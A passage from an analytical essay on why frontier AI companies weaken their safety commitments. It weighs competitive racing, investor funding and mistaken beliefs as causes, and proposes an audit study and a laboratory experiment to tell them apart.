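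The index found that Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic and OpenAI, have weakened or dropped their safety promises, which favours the race as an explanation. The four companies differ greatly in ownership and in how much outside money they need, which suggests a shared cause, and rivalry is the obvious one. But they also share an investment boom, so this evidence counts more against explanations based on one company's finances than against the influence of investors in general.

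A company's customers might also affect how much it discloses. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that companies selling mainly to businesses disclosed more than those selling to consumers or to both. IBM scored 95 out of 100, while the average was about 41. But the top three, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, aren't leading contenders in the race to AGI. Amazon is a leading contender that sells mainly to businesses, and it scored in the middle group with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Wan and colleagues think the differences mostly reflect how much each company cares about transparency. They may be right, but how much a company cares could depend on what its customers want.

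All these scores rely heavily on what companies publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that a company with few public commitments may be stricter internally than one with many. Companies under more scrutiny may simply have learned to write better documents.

### Two studies that could decide

The most useful study would begin before the moves it is meant to explain. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) recommends comparing the date of an apparent response to a rival with earlier plans for computing and deployment. For example, a company that released a model on a date it had chosen six months earlier was not reacting to a rival's launch the week before. The paper also recommends separating attempts to advance capabilities from defensive steps, such as giving more people access to a model that helps them protect their systems.

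Developers could give an independent auditor a confidential plan for each major model, with its release date, its testing schedule and a forecast of the risks. Researchers would list in advance the outside events they thought might matter, such as funding deadlines and elections. They would then measure how many days of testing each developer cut from its plan, and check whether the cuts followed those events or unexpected launches by rivals.

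The forecasts would help to identify mistakes. Catastrophes are too rare to check the forecasts against, but lesser incidents happen often enough. If developers predicted a 1% chance of a serious security failure for each of 200 releases, they should expect about two failures. If 12 occurred, they would have badly underestimated the risk.

Such a study would take years. Five developers that each release a major model every 15 weeks would produce about 70 releases in four years. If testing times typically vary by around ten days, and half the releases follow a rival's surprise launch, 70 releases would be enough to detect a reduction in testing time of about a week, but not one of a day or two. The companies would also have to agree to take part, or a law would have to require it. The race might change completely before the results came in.

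A laboratory experiment would be quicker. Someone could repeat the race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, but have an "investor" pay a bonus for each Unsafe move, whatever happened in the race. At a maximum risk of 60%, where players who stick to one move are in an assurance game, a bonus above about 1.15 points a round would turn the game into a prisoner's dilemma, and one above about 3.5 would turn it into a deadlock. If Unsafe play rose as the bonus increased, that would be direct evidence that a second arena can cause reckless moves. Another version could remove the rival to show how much of the risk-taking comes from competition. Neither version would show how strong these pressures are in a real company.

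### When all three explanations are true

The explanations can all apply to the same move. Suppose *w* is 0.2 in the funding example, so a developer should hold back only if it is more than 70% sure that its rival will. The true chance is 80%, but the developer believes it is 60%, so it races.

Without the funding, the developer would have needed to be only 50% sure, and would have held back. It would also have held back if it had judged its rival correctly, or if the rival had made a verifiable promise. The investors, the mistake and the rivalry were each necessary for the move, so it makes no sense to ask what percentage of it each one caused.

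In other cases, removing either cause alone changes nothing. If *w* is 0.6 and the developer thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival will hold back, it will race. Without the funding, it would still race, because 40% is below the 50% it would then need. It would also race if it knew that the true chance was 80%, because with the funding no level of confidence is enough. It would hold back only if the funding were removed and the mistake corrected. An analyst who tested each cause separately would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

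A better way to find which explanation contributes most is to estimate how many of a large set of race moves would not have happened if one thing had been different. For example, out of 100 moves, removing the outside payoff might have prevented 30, correcting the actors' beliefs 20, and a verifiable promise from the rival 60. These add up to more than 100 because some moves had several necessary causes. In another sample the total might be much lower than 100, because preventing many of the moves would have required removing two causes together.
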